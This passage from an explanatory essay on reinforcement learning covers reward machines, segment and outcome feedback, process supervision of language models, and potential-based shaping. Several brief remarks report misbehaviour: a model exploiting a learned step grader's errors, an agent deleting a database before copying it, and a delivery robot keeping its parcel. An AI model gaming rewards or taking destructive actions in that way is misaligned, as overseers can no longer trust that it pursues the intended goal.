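*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies records divided into m equal segments, each with its own label, as when a manager grades an evening in parts. It finds that extra segments hardly help if each label is the segment's total reward, but help much more if each label is a random yes or no whose probability depends on that total. In that case, the bounds on how much reward the agent loses while learning contain the factor exp(Tr/2m), where r is the largest reward for one step. With T = 20 and r = 1, this factor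 is about 22,000 for one segment and 12 for four. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to problems with too many states to treat one by one.

### Fetch the coffee, then deliver it

The light in the table records whether every action so far this evening has been right. A reward machine does the same for more complicated goals. It is a finite automaton, with a fixed, finite set of states and a rule for moving between them when certain events occur. Each move also gives a reward.

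Suppose the office robot should fetch a coffee from the kitchen and then deliver it to a desk. The kitchen, a corridor and the desk lie in a row, and the environment state contains only the robot's position. This machine expresses the task:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | Robot reaches the kitchen | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | Robot reaches the desk | u₀ | 0 |
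| u₁: coffee fetched | Robot reaches the kitchen | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: coffee fetched | Robot reaches the desk | u₂ | 1 |
| u₂: coffee delivered | Anything | u₂ | 0 |

A robot that starts in the corridor and visits the desk, the corridor, the kitchen, the corridor and the desk receives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The reward for reaching the desk is 0 the first time and 1 the second, so no reward function of position alone can express the task. But the reward for each move depends only on the robot's position, its action and the machine state, so it is Markov again on the pair (s, u).

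Dynamic programming also works again. With γ = 0.9, if the machine is in u₁, a robot in the corridor should go to the desk, for a value of 1. If the machine is in u₀, the robot should go to the kitchen first, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the delivery comes two steps later.

Researchers call this kind of problem a non-Markovian reward decision process. The environment is Markov, but the reward may depend on the history. In an office with 100 positions and four possible moves, there are over a trillion sequences of 20 moves, but only 300 pairs of position and machine state.

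The reward machine for the coffee task still gives no reward until the delivery, so the robot may wander for a long time before it receives any. A version of Q-learning for reward machines learns more from each move by updating its estimates for every machine state, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) explains. When the robot walks to the desk without coffee, it also learns what reward the same walk would have brought with coffee.

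*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses a similar idea in an algorithm called QR-Max. It builds on R-Max, an older algorithm that explores by assuming anything it hasn't tried often enough gives the maximum reward. Suppose ten tries of each move are enough. If R-Max treats the 300 pairs as unrelated, it needs 300 × 4 × 10 = 12,000 tries. QR-Max learns one map of the office and reuses it for every machine state, so it needs 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 tries, plus up to 300 observations of how the machine responds. With ten machine states, R-Max would need 40,000 tries, and QR-Max would need up to 5,000 tries and observations combined.

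Trapasso and colleagues tested QR-Max on five maps with seven reward machines each. They report that it needed 10 to 100 times less experience than R-Max and several other algorithms. QR-Max requires the agent to observe the reward machine's current state at every step, so someone must already have decided which facts about the past matter and built a way to track them.

### When nobody supplies the machine

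An agent can try to infer the machine from the rewards it receives, but noise can mislead it. Suppose the person at the desk tips between 0.9 and 1.1 for each coffee. The same sequence of events then pays 0.95 one evening and 1.04 the next, and no ordinary reward machine can produce both. Corazza and colleagues attach a range of possible rewards to each move of the machine. Their algorithm trains the agent with its current guess at the machine until the agent receives a reward too far from the expected value to be noise. The algorithm then searches for the smallest machine that fits everything observed so far.

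With enough exploration, this method converges to an optimal policy. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise and one that averages it out. The agent must know a bound on the noise beforehand, and the noise must be small enough that the agent can still tell apart rewards with different averages.

We may never be able to identify the right machine from old records, however many we have. Suppose every robot in the records went to the kitchen before the desk. A machine that rewards delivering coffee and one that rewards any visit to the desk would then fit every record equally well. If we thought the two were equally likely at first, we would still think so after a million records. We could tell them apart by seeing whether a robot gets a reward for visiting the desk without coffee.

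Murjani and Patel (2026) prove this in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* for a wider class of problems, in which observations can also depend on the past through a hidden automaton. Even records that pass through every automaton state may not be enough to distinguish two models. In their example, an agent in a maze can wait, which shows it "left" or "right" at random, or run to the far end. In one model, the agent sees its first observation again at the far end, and in the other, what it sees there is random. An agent that always waits reaches every automaton state of the first model, but its records never distinguish the two models.

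Murjani and Patel's algorithm takes two candidate models and checks whether records from a given policy could ever distinguish them. In three of their four test environments the records could not, which violated an assumption behind an earlier guarantee for this kind of learning. Adding an experiment the algorithm identified solved the problem each time. But the algorithm can only compare models that someone has already proposed.

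The agent can also learn a summary of the past without an explicit automaton, as recurrent networks do. Many methods train this summary to predict the next observation. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) train it directly to increase reward, together with the policy that uses it. On five tasks, their method compared favourably with two that learn by prediction. They also prove that their method eventually reaches a point where small changes to the policy stop helping, though a better policy may exist. The main term in their bound scales as T³·⁵/√K, where T is the episode length and K is the number of episodes. Doubling the episode length therefore requires 128 times as many episodes to keep that term constant.

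### Frequent rewards that teach the wrong thing

Designers can try to avoid these problems by adding small rewards along the way. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested several such rewards on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which steps worked. The table shows the share of episodes in which agents reached the end, averaged over ten training runs. GRU is a common recurrent network, and RetNet is a newer network with memory.

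| Reward | No memory | GRU | RetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the end | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for each new step along the path | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| The same, minus a tiny penalty for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent receives the second and third rewards about equally often, but only the second depends on what the agent has to remember. The penalty in the last row does not change which policy is best, but it stopped every agent from succeeding. Exploring incurred the penalty, so the agents learned not to explore. Adding a novelty bonus brought RetNet's success rate back to at least 0.55.

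### Final answers and reasoning steps

Researchers face a similar choice when they train language models to solve maths problems. Under outcome supervision, the model's reward depends on its final answer. Under process supervision, each reasoning step gets its own grade. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) did early studies of the difference. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) cite both for an advantage of process supervision, that it can correct a model that makes a mistake halfway through and still reaches the right answer.

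Lightman and colleagues had people check every reasoning step and trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, to predict those judgements. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% compared with a verifier trained only on final answers, a gain that would otherwise take an estimated eight times as much training compute. Training the verifier took about 0.001% of the compute used for pre-training, but that figure excludes the time people spent checking steps. Because the verifier judges finished solutions, the result doesn't show how well step grades work as rewards for the model that writes the solutions.

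A learned model's grades for individual steps are less trustworthy than a check of the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes final-answer rewards as reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is sound, but sparse. A learned step grader gives much denser feedback, but it can be biased, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

Training on outcomes can also teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that write out their thoughts before they predict whether a solution is right. The models' thoughts must contain information about the steps if the prediction is hard to make without checking, the models make few errors, and the outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct. The argument is weaker when a task can succeed despite bad steps. For example, an agent that deletes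 a database before copying it might still finish the job because somebody else had kept a backup.

### When is a final score enough?

Jia and colleagues prove that learning from final scores is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed final scores, then gives these estimates to an ordinary learning algorithm.

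The result depends on how well the records cover the behaviour that the agent might learn. For each state and action, Jia and colleagues compare how often the new policy reaches it with how often it appears in the records. The largest ratio is the concentrability C, and the error in the estimated return is at most proportional to

T³ᐟ² √(C/n),

where n is the number of records.

In the 20-step example, let the state be just the step number, and suppose the recorded actions were random. A policy that always acts correctly takes each right action twice as often as it appears in the records, so C = 2. If we compared whole sequences instead, the ratio would be 1,048,576, because the right sequence appears only about once in that many records. Jia and colleagues' main result is that the smaller ratio is enough, even though the feedback covers only whole sequences.

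For language models, this advantage largely disappears. The state is all the text so far, so a model can reach a given final state only by writing one particular text. Jia and colleagues note that this makes the ratio for states and actions essentially the same as the ratio for whole sequences. In the example, C rises from 2 to 1,048,576, and the same guarantee requires 524,288 times as many records.

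Pre-training can keep the ratio manageable. If a model already solves a problem 10% of the time, then a policy that produces only the model's correct solutions, in the same proportions, makes each one ten times as likely, so C is 10 regardless of how long the solutions are. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, C is a million.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data. Its coverage measure is small when one well-chosen dataset would give good coverage of everything that any of the agent's policies might do. In that case, the paper's algorithm learns from final scores with only about T times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The algorithm has to estimate rewards and values together, because if it fitted a reward model first and explored afterwards, it could fail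 to ever collect the data that would correct the model.

They also construct a two-step problem that the agent can learn from step rewards in about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of dimensions of the reward function. If the agent learns from final scores instead, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d.

Adding up step rewards can lose much of their information, because changes in one can cancel changes in another. Suppose the agent chooses a direction in d-dimensional space, and x measures how close it is to a hidden target direction. The first step gives a reward of x, and the second gives ½ − x if x is below ½ and nothing otherwise. An agent that sees the step rewards learns how close it is on every attempt. But the total is ½ whenever x is below ½, so it gives no information about which way to go. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a million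 has x above ½.

These results are compatible because they make different assumptions. The favourable ones assume that the final score is a sum of Markov step rewards, that the learner's set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, and that the data has good coverage. Ren and Xie's all-or-nothing reward is not a sum of Markov step rewards. The score in the two-step problem is, but the problem has so many different actions that no moderate amount of data covers them all. Step rewards make that problem easy because they have a simple shape, which lets the learner generalise from a few actions to the rest, but their sum lacks that shape.

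Ren and Xie, like Jia and colleagues, extend their results to Bradley–Terry comparisons, so a designer doesn't necessarily need numerical scores. But with comparisons, Jia and colleagues' bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns. If a judge almost always picks the better of two records, the choices reveal little about how much better it is, as with the gamble on a prize of 9 or 11.

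### Making step rewards from outcomes

A designer who can only check final answers can still reward individual steps. After each step, the model finishes the solution many times, and the share of correct answers estimates how promising that step is. The designer can turn these success rates into rewards in two ways, one of which can fail.

Suppose the current model chooses between two methods with equal probability. The routine method succeeds 90% of the time. The clever method succeeds exactly when the model takes the right next step, which it does half the time. The success rate is therefore 70% before the model chooses, 90% after it chooses the routine method, and 50% after it chooses the clever one.

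| Solution | Success rate after each step | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method | 0.9, then 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Clever method with the right next step | 0.5, then 1 | 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

If each step's reward is the success rate itself, the routine method scores higher, even though the clever one is better when the model carries it out correctly. Rewarding the change in the success rate avoids this problem, because the changes add up to the final success rate minus the starting rate and so rank solutions correctly.

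The change in the success rate is the advantage A(s, a) from the experiment with the virtual dog. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy can serve as a step reward if the estimates are accurate and the data cover what the new policy does. They also prove that using raw success rates instead can lead to the wrong policy. The more general condition in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) is that every action that is best under the step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. Rewarding changes in the success rate meets this condition because it is a case of potential-based shaping.

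Learning from rewards on whole histories takes extra computation. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 100 attempts is typically off by about 5 percentage points. Making such an estimate for each step of a 20-step solution takes 2,000 attempts.

### Choosing between the two

A useful first measurement is how often the current policy succeeds. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 steps of a task right in 12% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from a single reward at the end. With 100 steps, it succeeds in about one attempt in 38,000. Dividing those 100 steps into five 20-step segments and rewarding each one would bring the success rate back to 12% per segment, as long as the judge can tell whether a segment went well.

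When the designer knows which facts about the past matter, as in the coffee example, a reward machine is usually the better choice because it gives the learner the missing memory without changing the goal. If nobody can list those facts in advance, the manager may have to score each evening as a whole and accept slower learning.

Step rewards from a person or a learned grader make sense when progress is easier to recognise than to describe. They also let an overseer object to a suspicious step before it earns a reward, as in MONA. But if they replace the final mark, their errors become part of the goal, as happened with the delivery robot that kept its parcel instead of delivering it. It is safer to keep the final mark as the goal and add step rewards only as potential-based shaping. Errors in the shaping then can't change which policy is best, though they can still misdirect exploration.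 The designer still has to check that training works, because the agents on the invisible path never reached the end when trained with a penalty that left the best policy unchanged.
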